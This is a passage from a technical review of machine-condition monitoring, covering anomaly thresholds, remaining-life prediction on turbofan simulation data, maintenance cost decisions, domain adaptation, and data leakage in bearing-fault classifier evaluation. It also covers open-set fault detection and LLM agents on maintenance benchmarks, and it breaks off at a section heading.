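Suppose a pump has a temperature sensor at each end of its shaft. Each sensor's residual has a standard deviation of 1°C, and the two residuals have a correlation of 0.8 because changes in room temperature affect both. If both sensors read 2°C above the prediction, *D*² is 4.4. If one reads 2°C above and the other 2°C below, *D*² is 40. In both cases each sensor is only two standard deviations from its prediction, but the second combination almost never occurs in a healthy pump.

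The alarm threshold comes from the healthy data. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, *D*² for two sensors exceeds 9.2 in 1% of healthy readings. Real residuals often have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so it is safer to base the threshold on distances in healthy data that the model did not train on. A 1% rate is also far too high for hourly readings, because one healthy pump would trigger about 88 false alarms a year.

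The choice of inputs can hide a fault. If a bearing warms by 0.01°C an hour, a model that predicts each temperature from the last one will have almost no residual, even after 1,000 hours and a rise of 10°C. Predicting the temperature from load, speed and room temperature avoids this. A model may also treat a fault as normal because one of the "healthy" machines in its training data already had it. A large distance from the healthy data shows only that something is unusual. Finding the cause still requires a diagnosis, since it may be a fault, a new product on the line or a loose sensor.

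### Estimating remaining life from run-to-failure records

The field's most familiar test of remaining useful life (RUL) prediction is C-MAPSS, a collection of simulated histories of turbofan aircraft engines. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025) describes its four subsets. The simplest, FD001, has 100 training engines and 100 test engines, which all run at sea level and develop wear in the high-pressure compressor. FD004 has about 500 engines, six operating conditions and two kinds of fault. Each row is a snapshot of three operating settings and 21 sensor readings, taken during one operating cycle. Training records continue until the engine fails, while test records stop earlier, and the task is to predict how many cycles each test engine has left.

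In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008) simulated engine wear by making losses of flow and efficiency grow exponentially from a random starting point. A simulated engine fails when the smallest of several operating margins reaches zero. This method can run hundreds of engines to failure, which no airline would allow, but every run relies on the same assumption about how wear develops.

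To train a model, engineers cut each engine's history into sliding windows. An engine that fails after 200 cycles gives 171 windows of 30 cycles, and each window is labelled with the remaining useful life (RUL) at its last cycle. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so putting some in the training data and others in the test data would inflate the apparent accuracy. The model, often a convolutional or recurrent network, learns to predict a window's label, usually by minimising the average squared error.

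Most researchers also cap the label. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, use the common rule for C-MAPSS:

RUL label = min(failure cycle − current cycle, 125).

For the engine that fails at cycle 200, the label stays at 125 until cycle 75 and then falls by one each cycle. Capping the label is sensible for training because sensor readings from a nearly new engine contain little information about whether it has 180 or 250 cycles left. A prediction of 125 from such a model means that the engine has 125 or more cycles left.

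Capping the test labels as well is harder to justify, because it removes the hardest cases from the score. Chen and colleagues had their strongest agent implement four published methods on FD004. Under the papers' protocol, which caps the test labels, three of the four had errors of 13.7 to 18.7 cycles, close to their published results. When the agent built the same methods to predict true remaining life and tested them against it, all four had errors of 31 to 37 cycles on the same engines. Even among engines within 125 cycles of failure, where the cap changes no labels, the errors were 25 to 34 cycles.

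### Late and early predictions

The usual summary of these errors, the root mean square error, treats an overestimate and an underestimate alike. NASA's score for C-MAPSS penalises overestimates more heavily. With *e* as the predicted RUL minus the true RUL, each engine contributes

exp(−*e*/13) − 1 if *e* is negative (early),

exp(*e*/10) − 1 if *e* is zero or positive (late).

Lower scores are better, and a perfect prediction scores zero. A prediction 20 cycles late scores exp(2) − 1 = 6.4, while one 20 cycles early scores exp(20/13) − 1 = 3.7.

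Because the penalty grows exponentially with the error, a few bad predictions can dominate the total score. A prediction 100 cycles late scores about 22,000, as much as 3,400 predictions that are each 20 cycles late. In *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, Wang, Ragab and colleagues (2025) report an average of 35,936 per engine for a model they trained on one C-MAPSS subset and tested on another. Among 100 test engines, a single prediction about 151 cycles late could produce that average.

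The constants 13 and 10 are also specific to this contest. They make a prediction that is 20 cycles late 1.7 times as bad as one that is 20 cycles early, whereas the missed failure in the earlier pump example cost 99 times as much as a needless inspection. Operators should choose a model based on their own costs and use the NASA score mainly for comparison with published work.

### From an estimate to a decision

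The simplest way to act on RUL estimates is to group them into bands. Shamim and colleagues label an engine healthy when it has more than 80 cycles left, in early degradation from 40 to 80, advanced from 10 to 40 and critical at 10 or below. Their model assigned 84% of test windows from FD001 to the correct band. An operator could choose an action for each band, but fixed limits don't account for the cost of a failure, the date of the next planned stop or the uncertainty in the estimate.

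A calculation with those three quantities is still fairly short. Suppose the next planned stop for a pump is 30 days away and the estimated RUL of its bearing is 50 days. If past errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 days, the chance of failure before the stop is about 9%. Replacing the bearing now costs $50,000, an inspection costs $5,000 and an unplanned failure costs $500,000. An inspection catches 80% of the bearings that would otherwise fail before the stop, and the crew replaces those. With a failure probability *p*, the expected costs in dollars are

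no action: 500,000 × *p*

inspect: 5,000 + (0.8 × 50,000 + 0.2 × 500,000) × *p*

repair now: 50,000.

| Estimated RUL | Chance of failure within 30 days | No action | Inspect | Repair now | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 days | 0.04% | $200 | $5,100 | $50,000 | No action |
| 50 days | 9% | $45,600 | $17,800 | $50,000 | Inspect |
| 35 days | 37% | $184,700 | $56,700 | $50,000 | Repair now |

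With these costs, the crew should repair now if the estimate is below about 37 days, inspect between 37 and 63 days, and leave the pump alone above 63. If the standard deviation were 30 days instead of 15, the limits would move to 44 and 96 days. The crew should therefore inspect more often and repair earlier when the forecast is less certain, even if the estimate is the same. The calculation leaves out the value of the bearing life that an early replacement wastes, and it works only if the operator has a realistic measure of the forecast's error.

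*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on maintenance tasks, includes a tool that calculates the remaining useful life (RUL) at which maintenance becomes worthwhile. Its inputs are an RUL estimate, the costs of planned maintenance and failure, and a safety margin.

### Moving a model to another machine

A model that works on one machine often does worse on the next, because load, speed, mounting and manufacturing differences all change the signals. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in service. Collecting new failure data for every machine would be slow and expensive. Domain adaptation is meant to avoid this by using labelled data from one machine, the source, and unlabelled data from another, the target.

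In a common form of domain adaptation, a network has an encoder that turns each window of readings into features, a predictor that estimates remaining useful life (RUL) from the features, and a domain classifier that predicts which machine they came from. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the RUL error on the source machine. It also adjusts the domain classifier to reduce its classification error and the encoder to increase that error. If the domain classifier does no better than chance, the features look alike on both machines, and the predictor is more likely to work on the target machine. Other methods omit the domain classifier and directly reduce a statistical distance between the two sets of features.

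Wang and colleagues compared eight such methods on the 12 possible transfers between C-MAPSS subsets. Without adaptation, the average root mean square error was 36.4 cycles. The best method, CADA, reduced it to 21.9, but another raised it to 41.0. Adaptation helped most where the unadapted model did badly. On the transfer from FD003 to FD001, CADA cut the error from 60.8 to 22.5 cycles. The unadapted model's error was only 17.2 cycles on the transfer from FD001 to FD002, and seven of the eight methods increased it.

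The ranking also changed on N-CMAPSS, a newer set of simulated engine failures that Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues introduced in *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions* (2020). A method called ConsDANN did best there, with an average error of 15.8 cycles, compared with 19.9 for CADA and 24.0 without adaptation. In one of the six transfers, every method did worse than no adaptation. An operator with no failure data from the new engine would have no direct way to tell whether adaptation had helped or hurt.

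Transferring a model from one machine to another is difficult partly because their data may cover different stages of life. A new engine has mostly healthy data, while the source engine's data continue until it fails. Making the two datasets look alike could match healthy readings from the new engine with readings taken when the source engine was worn. Wang and colleagues describe methods that align the healthy and degraded stages separately, but these methods need some way to tell where degradation begins.

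Even two bearings of the same type can differ enough that a classifier trained on one misdiagnoses the other. Chen and colleagues' agent implemented three networks with published accuracies of 99.7% to 99.9% on bearings from Paderborn University. When one bearing of each class was left out of training, the networks classified 58% to 67% of cases correctly. All three mistook the unfamiliar inner-race fault for an outer-race fault, a distinction that the fault-frequency formulas make. Chen and colleagues could not obtain the original papers' data splits, so the original tests may have differed.

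### Models pretrained on other time series

A time-series foundation model is trained on a large, varied collection of series, usually to forecast their next values. Engineers can then reuse the model for a machine that has little data of its own. In *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of one such model, Chronos-2, fixed and trained only a small network to turn its features into an RUL estimate.

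The data came from two types of Nokia device, with 87 and 51 sensor channels. Using windows of five hourly readings, the method had an average error of 44 days on the first device type, compared with 88 for the best conventional model. On the second type, the errors were 64 and 95 days. A plain linear layer on top of Chronos-2 had an average error of 60 days on the first type, so much of the gain came from the pretrained features. Extending the window to 80 readings roughly halved the error again.

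These are large improvements, but predictions that are off by several weeks are more useful for ordering parts than for choosing between two maintenance stops a month apart. El-Ghoussani and colleagues also split their data by date, not by device, so their test shows how well the model works on later readings but may not show how well it would work on devices absent from the training data.

Chen and colleagues found much less benefit on unseen machines. They adapted Chronos-2 and another foundation model, MOMENT, to each of their datasets with one fixed procedure. The two scored 11.2 and 12.5 on average, about the same as the automated model search without extra features. They did well on some bearings but scored below 2 on at least ten datasets, including C-MAPSS. More tuning for each machine might have helped. Li and colleagues also got mixed results when they predicted the life of batteries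 that were not in the training data. A small foundation model called TTM had an average error of 13.5 cycles after adaptation, compared with 31.8 for Chronos and 28.4 for simple linear regression.

Another approach uses a pretrained model without further training. In *TSFM in-context learning for time-series classification of bearing health status* (2025), Tokic, Djukanović and colleagues at Siemens give a foundation model labelled vibration examples as part of its input, and the model estimates the class of a new recording from a servo-press motor. A plant could add a fault category by adding examples of it, which would be convenient where faults are rare.

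### Language-model agents

Large language models can now write diagnostic software. In Chen and colleagues' test, an agent received a description of the machine and data from some units, and had two hours to deliver a working program. The four most capable agents had average scores between 30.8 and 43.0, with GPT-6 Astra scoring highest. Automated model search using a bank of generic features scored 18.7.

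The strongest agent also implemented 20 published methods on four of the datasets, and only six of the 30 resulting models beat its own designs. It recognised 22 of the 24 datasets from their documentation, so it may have remembered solutions. However, its lead over automated search was about the same on less-known datasets (24 points) as on famous ones (23 points).

Chen and colleagues then tested why the strongest agent did better. They had it follow a plan of a few hundred words from the weakest of the four agents, and its score fell from 44.2 to 31.5, almost exactly the weakest agent's level. When it had to write its own plan without seeing the data, it scored 29.5. Most of its advantage therefore came from experimenting on the machine's own data, and general knowledge of PHM contributed much less.

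Qwen3.6, a model small enough to run on a local workstation, scored 14.3 and failed to deliver a working program in 17 of 58 runs, which matters for plants that don't let their data leave the site. The strongest agent always delivered a working program, but nearly one in ten of its programs did worse than the simple baseline, so an engineer would still need to check each one before using it.

Agents can also operate existing tools. *PHMForge* tests this with 99 scenarios written by maintenance specialists, such as estimating an engine's RUL or checking a safety rule, and 39 tools based on published methods. Claude Opus 4.6, since succeeded by Opus 5.5, solved 80.8% of the scenarios with the specialised tools and 25% without them. Most failures came from calling the right tools in the wrong order. The success rate fell from 84.1% on familiar equipment to 42.7% when the agent had to apply bearing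 diagnostics to motors.

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel and Zhou, 2025), an earlier test, covers more than 140 questions about sensor data, failure modes and work orders. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that the best model on that test, GPT-4.1, completed about 65% of tasks when it chose helpers step by step, but only about 38% when it planned everything in advance. These figures come from a much older model, but the paper's suggestion to leave counting and matching to ordinary database software is still reasonable, because such software does both reliably.

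A language model can also make the final diagnosis after seeing a conventional classifier's answer. Kim tested this with seven language models on 150 simulated runs of a chemical plant, each in one of six conditions. Without the classifier's answer, the language models averaged 64.7% accuracy. With it, they reached 77.4%, but the classifier alone reached 83.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either source had it would have given 92.8%.

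The main problem was that the language models often stayed wrong when the classifier was right. In 295 cases the classifier was right and the language model was initially wrong, and in 140 of them the final answer was still wrong. The reverse error was less common, with the language models abandoning 15 of 99 correct answers when the classifier was wrong. Telling them explicitly to weigh the two sources did not help, and average accuracy slipped to 76.1%. Adding a language model to a plant's established classifier could therefore make diagnoses worse, and operators would not notice if they compared the combination only with the language model alone.

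## Testing a fault classifier without overstating its accuracy

Researchers often report accuracies above 99% for classifiers that diagnose bearing faults. Accuracy tends to fall considerably when the test uses bearings that were not in the training data. The usual cause is data leakage, in which the training and test data share information that the model will not have in service.

### How a model can recognise the bearing

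Two bearings with the same fault do not vibrate identically. Matania, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance* that taking a test rig apart to change the bearing often alters the vibration in ways unrelated to the fault. They cite researchers at the bearing maker SKF, who found that a model for grading fault severity had learned how the rig transmits vibration instead of anything about the damage.

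Suppose a laboratory records one bearing with a pitted inner ring and one with a pitted outer ring, and cuts each recording into 100 windows. If 80 windows from each bearing go into training and the other 20 into the test, the model can classify every test window correctly by recognising which bearing it came from, which would not help it diagnose a third bearing.

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, distinguish four ways to divide the data.

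| Split by | What is new in the test | What the two sets still share |
|---|---|---|
| Segment | A different part of the same recording | Recording, operating condition, bearing |
| Repetition | Another recording under the same condition | Operating condition, bearing |
| Operating condition | A different load or speed | Bearing |
| Physical bearing | A different bearing | Machine and sensors |

Splitting the data by operating condition, so that the model trains at one load and is tested at another, is a less demanding test than it looks because the same bearings appear in both sets. Some researchers split by fault size instead, which keeps the bearings separate only if each one has a single fault size. In a University of Ottawa dataset, every damaged bearing appears with both a weak and a strong fault, so splitting by size would put the same bearings in both sets.

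Leakage can occur even when the data are split by bearing. If all the faulty recordings contain electrical interference that the healthy ones lack, a model can classify the recordings by the interference rather than the fault.

### A simulation with a known best score

Vieira and colleagues first show the effect on simulated data, for which they could calculate the best possible accuracy. They simulated 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples each. Every sample has three features that indicate a fault, which average 1.5 in faulty bearings and 0 in healthy ones. Every sample also has 48 identity features, one for each bearing, and a bearing's own identity feature averages 8. All the features have random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

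The best rule for a new bearing is to average the three fault features and raise an alarm above 0.75. Averaging cuts the noise to 1/√3, or 0.58, so the threshold is 1.3 standard deviations from each group's mean. The rule is therefore right with probability

Φ(1.5 × √3 / 2) = 90.3%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. No classifier can do better on new bearings, because their identity features say nothing about faults.

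Vieira and colleagues then trained a logistic regression classifier, which uses a weighted sum of all the features, and a decision tree limited to three successive questions. On new samples from the training bearings, logistic regression scored above the 90.3% ceiling and looked like the better model. On unseen bearings, the tree did better once the training set had at least four bearings. It could not memorise many bearings with three questions, so it had to use the fault features. A leaky test can therefore exaggerate a model's accuracy and lead an engineer to choose the worse model.

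### Keeping the model fixed and changing the test

Vieira and colleagues summarise four earlier studies of real bearings in which accuracy fell from near 100% to between about 40% and 60% under stricter splits. One of them, *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues, 2024), applied six diagnosis methods to two datasets and found differences in accuracy of over 40% depending on the split.

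Matania and colleagues got an even starker result with two simple classifiers on the Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) data. Accuracy was close to 90% when they assigned segments to the training and test sets at random. When they kept each fault entirely in one set, accuracy fell below what they would have got by always guessing the most common answer. The dataset has 416 recordings but, by their count, only 12 distinct faults. The classifiers used only four general features, such as variance and kurtosis, so better features might have improved the results.

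Vieira and colleagues raise a fair objection to such comparisons. Moving some bearings into the test set leaves fewer for training, so the model may do worse because it has seen less variety. The objection applies less to Matania and colleagues, who held out one fault at a time and so lost little training data. To rule out the effect of training data, Vieira and colleagues trained a model once and then changed only the test set.

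The researchers tested a convolutional network on three bearing datasets. For the Ottawa dataset, they trained on the first 80% of each recording and left out the strong-fault recordings of the training bearings. Two leaky tests then used data from those same bearings. One used the omitted strong-fault recordings, and the other used the last 20% of each training recording. For the Paderborn University dataset, they trained on three of the four operating conditions and 15 of the 20 repetitions, and held back the last quarter of each recording. For the CWRU dataset, they trained on only three recordings, one per fault type, all with the same load and fault size.

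The scores below are AUROCs averaged over the fault types, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The columns show what the network received as input.

| Dataset | Test data | Raw signal | Spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | Unseen bearings | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Ottawa | Training bearings, stronger fault | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Ottawa | Training recordings, later segment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
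| Paderborn | Unseen bearings | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Paderborn | Training bearings, new condition | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Paderborn | Training bearings, new repetition | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paderborn | Training recordings, later segment | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CWRU | Unseen bearings | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| CWRU | Training bearings, new load | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CWRU | Training recordings, later segment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

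Each comparison uses the same model, so a lack of training variety cannot explain the gaps. The raw-signal model for Paderborn scored close to chance on unseen bearings and almost perfectly on new repetitions from bearings it was trained on. Leakage also changed which input looked best. The envelope spectrum gave clearly better results on unseen Paderborn bearings, but a researcher who split the data by operating condition would have chosen the ordinary spectrum.

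Testing on bearings already seen in training had the smallest effect on the Ottawa data, probably because each bearing there also appears in a healthy state. Recognising the bearing therefore reveals which fault it might have, but not whether the fault has developed yet.

The CWRU gap is harder to interpret because an unseen bearing in that test always had a different fault size too, which may explain part of the drop. One raw-signal model scored perfectly on its training bearings at new loads, but on unseen bearings it scored 0.95 for inner-ring faults, 0.79 for ball faults and 0.54 for outer-ring faults. Its internal features were very similar across recordings of the same bearing but inconsistent across bearings with the same fault, which suggests it had mostly memorised the bearings.

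### More bearings help more than more recordings

Vieira and colleagues also tuned their models properly and tested them on 100 different splits of the data by bearing. This time they added a dataset from Hanoi University of Science and Technology.

| Dataset | Bearings | Recordings | Best model | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 20 | 60 | Network, spectrum | 0.93 |
| CWRU | 20 | 144 | Random forest | 0.85 |
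| Hanoi | 33 | 99 | Random forest | 0.81 |
| Paderborn | 17 | 1,360 | Network, envelope spectrum | 0.80 |

Paderborn has by far the most recordings but the lowest score. Its recordings add little variety because they come from only 17 bearings, each recorded 80 times. The score may also be lower because the Paderborn bearings came from several manufacturers and their damage developed during accelerated life tests, whereas technicians deliberately made the faults in the CWRU and Hanoi bearings.

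A controlled test on the Ottawa data supports the explanation based on variety. The researchers trained on one, two, three or four bearings for each fault type and kept the total amount of training the same. With three bearings per type, the network went through 36 recordings 600 times, and with two it went through 24 recordings 900 times. Scores rose with the number of bearings, as they did on the other three datasets, although CWRU allowed only two settings. However, each bearing added to the training set leaves one fewer for the test.

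The random forest used general vibration measures and the envelope's strength at the calculated fault frequencies. On CWRU it scored 0.85, against 0.75 for the best network. Vieira and colleagues suspect that leaky tests have helped make deep learning popular in this field, because larger models are better at memorising. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

### How common leaky tests are

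Vieira and colleagues cite earlier reviews of studies published between 2008 and 2020. Of the 41 papers in those reviews that used the Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) bearing data, 40 had test designs that could overstate a classifier's accuracy.

Wheat and colleagues examined 55 papers that used the Paderborn data. Vieira and colleagues date these papers to 2020–2024. Only six dealt with leakage properly, ten were likely to have suffered from it, and the other 39 are in neither group. It is therefore fair to say that 49 papers failed to rule out leakage, but not that all 49 had inflated results.

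Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by condition and one gave no details, so none described a split by bearing. All 18 reported results of at least 94%, and five reported 100%. The researchers chose ten of the papers at random from a search of one leading journal and gathered the other eight from elsewhere. The sample is too small and informal to give a precise rate for the field.

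Leakage also occurs outside engineering. Vieira and colleagues cite a survey that found it in at least 294 papers across 17 scientific fields.

### Choosing a score

Even in a leak-free test, accuracy is misleading when one class dominates, as in the circuit-board competition. Laboratory datasets often consist mostly of faulty samples, whereas data from most factories is mostly healthy. In *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches*, Abburi, Chaudhary and colleagues counted 4,215 faulty windows and 210 healthy ones in their version of the CWRU data.

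Their results on FEMTO, a collection of 17 bearings that ran to failure, show the opposite imbalance. A random forest was 94% accurate overall, but the average of its accuracies on the healthy and faulty classes was only 56%. Together these figures imply that it missed more than 80% of the faulty windows.

Accuracy over several fault classes also counts every mistake equally. Confusing an inner-ring fault with an outer-ring fault usually matters little because, as Matania and colleagues note, the crew will probably replace the whole bearing anyway, but classifying a bearing with either fault as healthy could have serious consequences. A conventional multiclass model also outputs only one class, so it cannot report two faults at once unless their combination has its own class.

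Rosa, Braga and Silva proposed a multi-label approach in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024), and Vieira and colleagues extended it to the other datasets. The model predicts separately whether each fault is present. If the labels are ordered inner ring, outer ring, ball, a healthy bearing is [0, 0, 0] and a bearing with inner-ring and ball faults is [1, 0, 1]. Each fault has its own ROC curve, and the operator can set a lower threshold for the more dangerous faults. The AUROC for each fault does not depend on how common that fault is in the test data.

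This approach also makes better use of scarce healthy data, because a bearing with an outer-ring fault can serve as a negative example for the inner-ring label. CWRU has only two healthy bearings, one at each end of the motor. To avoid leakage, Vieira and colleagues trained on healthy signals from one end and tested on signals from the other. Each test therefore included only one healthy bearing, far too few to prove that a false alarm rate meets a requirement.

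In the Hanoi data, 14 of the 33 bearings have two faults, so the data can be used to test classifiers on combined faults. With random forests, the multi-label version detected a higher percentage of ball faults than a seven-class version, by over 20 points at the same false positive rate, and the two were about equal on outer-ring faults. Removing all combined faults from training lowered the multi-label model's average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.75. That model could still predict two faults together, but the multiclass model no longer could.

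An average AUROC can be high even when the classifier detects one of the faults poorly, so the ROC curve for each fault matters. The table gives the best models' false positive rates when the threshold is low enough to detect 90% of the cases of each fault.

| Dataset | Inner ring | Outer ring | Ball | Cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 7% | 8% | 9% | 46% |
| CWRU | 27% | 42% | 35% | – |
| Paderborn | 24% | 60% | – | – |

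None of these false-positive rates would meet the 5% limit in the Army's older handbook. The comparison is rough, because a false positive here can be a bearing with a different fault as well as a healthy one. The rates also add up across labels, as they do across the vibration channels on a helicopter. A "no" for every label means only that the model found none of the faults it was trained to detect.

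### Overlapping windows in run-to-failure data

When engineers cut run-to-failure records into overlapping windows, data can easily leak between the training and test sets. In July 2026, Shamim and colleagues tested this with a network that estimates condition and remaining useful life (RUL) together. They used a recording from NASA's IMS collection of bearings run on a rig until failure, and labelled each window's condition by its position in the recording.

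The network's accuracy was 99.9% when overlapping windows were cut from the recording and divided at random between training and test sets. A first attempt to divide the recording into separate chunks before cutting the windows produced only 16 chunks, and some classes were missing from the test set. With 44 chunks, accuracy averaged 30% and ranged from 20% to 60% between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

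There were three classes by then, so 30% is about what guessing would achieve. Always choosing the first class, which covers 55% of the recording, would probably have done better. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers merged four classes into three partway through. One recording also gives a network very little to learn from, so the result does not show that the design would fail with more data.

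Splitting by chunk removes the overlap but does not test the model on a new machine. The 84% accuracy that Shamim and colleagues report for the C-MAPSS engines also comes from such a split. Their chunks were about 150 cycles long and the engines lasted 206 cycles on average, so chunks from the same engine could be in both the training and test sets. The figure may still be too high for unseen engines.

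Their results also show why a joint model needs a separate check on each output. Over five training runs on a hydraulic rig, accuracy in classifying the condition stayed between 72% and 73%, while the *R*² for the remaining useful life (RUL) estimates ranged from −1.06 to 0.36. An *R*² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always giving the average.

### Designing a sound test

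The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on what will be new to the model in service. If it will monitor replacement bearings in the same machine, the test bearings must not appear in the training data. If it will be installed on other machines, the test set should contain only machines left out of training. Plant operators often know which sensor produced a signal but not which bearing was in place at the time. In that case, Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor and keeping neighbouring sensors in the same set, because each may pick up vibration from the neighbouring bearing.

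The engineer should split the data before cutting windows, scaling values, selecting features or creating altered copies for training, because each of these steps can carry information from the test set into the model. Choosing settings can do the same, so it requires separate validation data. Vieira and colleagues chose settings on five splits and measured performance on 100 others, but the same bearings recur across the splits, so the validation and test data are not fully separate. Reserving some bearings for the final test would be cleaner, though few public datasets have enough bearings to do this.

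It also helps to run simple alternatives on the same split, such as a classifier that always gives the same answer and a random forest with envelope features. Networks need several training runs, because the best of several noisy results is likely to overstate accuracy. In *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik repeated their most promising networks three times, and the averages were never higher than the single runs that had singled those networks out.

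The final report should give the detection and false alarm rates for each fault, at a threshold chosen before the test, along with the number of separate bearings used to calculate each rate. The classifier needs a separate test on deliberately altered sensor data.

Good performance under one kind of change is weak evidence of good performance under another. Knap and colleagues measured macro-F1, a score that gives each class equal weight and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Their network scored 1.00 on CWRU when only the load changed. On Paderborn, the final models scored about 0.64 when trained on artificial damage and tested on natural damage, and only 0.33 to 0.36 on unseen bearings. Random guessing among the four classes in the unseen-bearing test would score roughly 0.25. That test held out only four bearings, one per class, so a different choice of bearings could have given a rather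 different score.

A test on other equipment also requires compatible data. When Knap and colleagues trained on CWRU recordings sampled at 12 kHz and tested on others sampled at 48 kHz, the best score was 0.36. They did not convert the recordings to a common rate, so a window of 2,048 readings covered a quarter as much time in the test as in training. Converting them would probably have prevented some of the failure. Moving to a different machine also changes the signal itself, and the model may then need the domain adaptation methods described earlier.

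Some strict tests have produced high scores. The original Paderborn paper from 2016 reported 98.3% accuracy, apparently on bearings absent from training, and two later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results, even though the instructions for the splits were clear. The difference may come from better features or training, or from the choice of bearings. In Vieira and colleagues' own Paderborn tests, the best model's AUROC averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.13 between splits, so some selections of bearings were much easier than others.

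Abburi and colleagues also report 99% accuracy on unseen FEMTO bearings with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. It did well on both the healthy and faulty classes, so class imbalance does not explain the score. But the labels came from an algorithm that grouped the recordings by their vibration spectra, and the classifier's features came from the same signals. The classifier may have learned to reproduce that grouping, which is easier than detecting damage confirmed by taking the bearing apart.

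## Handling unfamiliar faults, failing sensors and uncertain predictions

Even a strict test on unseen bearings covers only the faults in the dataset. In service, a machine may develop a fault absent from the training data, or a sensor may fail while the machine is healthy. Engineers can design a model to withhold predictions in doubtful cases (abstention) and attach an error range to the predictions it does make. Both methods become less dependable when operating conditions change, and each withheld prediction takes up someone's time.

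### Why a new fault gets an old name

Most neural-network classifiers calculate a score *z* for each category and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Suppose a classifier has three categories (healthy, inner-ring fault and outer-ring fault) and the bearing's cage cracks. The three probabilities still add up to 100%, so the classifier has to assign the crack to one of those categories.

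Softmax probabilities also depend only on the differences between scores, not on how high the scores are overall. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 give the first category a probability of about 98%, and so do scores of −5, −9 and −10, even though such low scores may mean that the reading resembles none of the categories. The multi-label models described earlier don't have to choose between faults, but if they output "no" for every fault they were trained to detect, a new fault looks healthy.

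A simple remedy is to reject any case whose highest predicted probability is below a limit. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) tested this rule and five other existing rules on a simulated chemical plant. The classifier learned 13 states of the plant, and the test added a fault it had not seen. All six rules wrongly rejected only 1% to 2% of the known states, but on average each accepted more than half of the unknown faults as known states.

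The same fault can look different in each operating mode, so its readings form separate clusters. A single boundary wide enough to hold them all would also include unknown faults. Li and colleagues therefore model each cluster separately. They measure a new reading's Mahalanobis distance from the nearest cluster in its predicted category, and reject the reading if it is much further out than the training readings were. This method accepted only 1.28% of unknown faults and wrongly rejected 1.12% of known states. The training and test data covered the same operating modes, so Li and colleagues did not test how the method performs when a plant enters a new one.

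*Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (Zhu, Long and Yuan, 2026) tests a classifier with changes in speed or load and unknown faults at the same time. The classifier rejects a reading if it is more than three standard deviations from the nearest category, or if its distance to the nearest category is more than 0.3 times its distance to the second nearest. The second rule catches cases that fall between two known faults. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on known cases and the rejection rate for unknown ones. A model with 95% on the first and 20% on the second scores 33%, whereas a plain average would give 57.5%.

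### A classifier that can report a lack of evidence

An evidential classifier keeps the information that softmax discards. It treats exp(*z*ᵢ) as the amount of evidence for a category and adds 1 to each amount before calculating the probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = (exp(*z*ᵢ) + 1) / Σⱼ (exp(*z*ⱼ) + 1).

Scores of 5, 1 and 0 now give the first category a probability of 96%, while scores of −5, −9 and −10 give each category about 33%. The model can then abstain when the probabilities are too evenly spread. The usual measure of spread is the entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1.

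*Fault Diagnosis of Wind Turbine Gearboxes Based on Transfer Learning* (Wei, 2024) combines this method with an extra category for unknown faults. No real examples of unknown faults were available for training, so Wei made artificial ones, half by summing signals from two known faults and half by adding random spikes to healthy signals. The model treats a reading as unknown if it falls into the extra category or its entropy is above 0.8.

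Wei ran ten tests on data from two gearbox rigs, each with one fault left out of training. The combined method averaged 86.9% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary convolutional network with the same entropy limit. An evidential network without the artificial signals averaged 75.0%, so evidential outputs alone did not help. In one test, no method reached 60%.

Another test left out an inner-ring fault in a planet bearing, which supports one of the gears that circle the central gear. The combined method classified 60% of these faulty samples as healthy without the entropy limit and 22% with it. With the limit, it flagged the other 78% as unknown and did not flag any healthy samples. A variant of the method flagged 98% of the faulty samples but also 14% of the healthy ones.

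The best entropy limit was 0.58 in one test and 0.86 in another. An operator could not find the best value in advance without examples of the faults the model is meant to flag as unfamiliar.

### Making probabilities match outcomes

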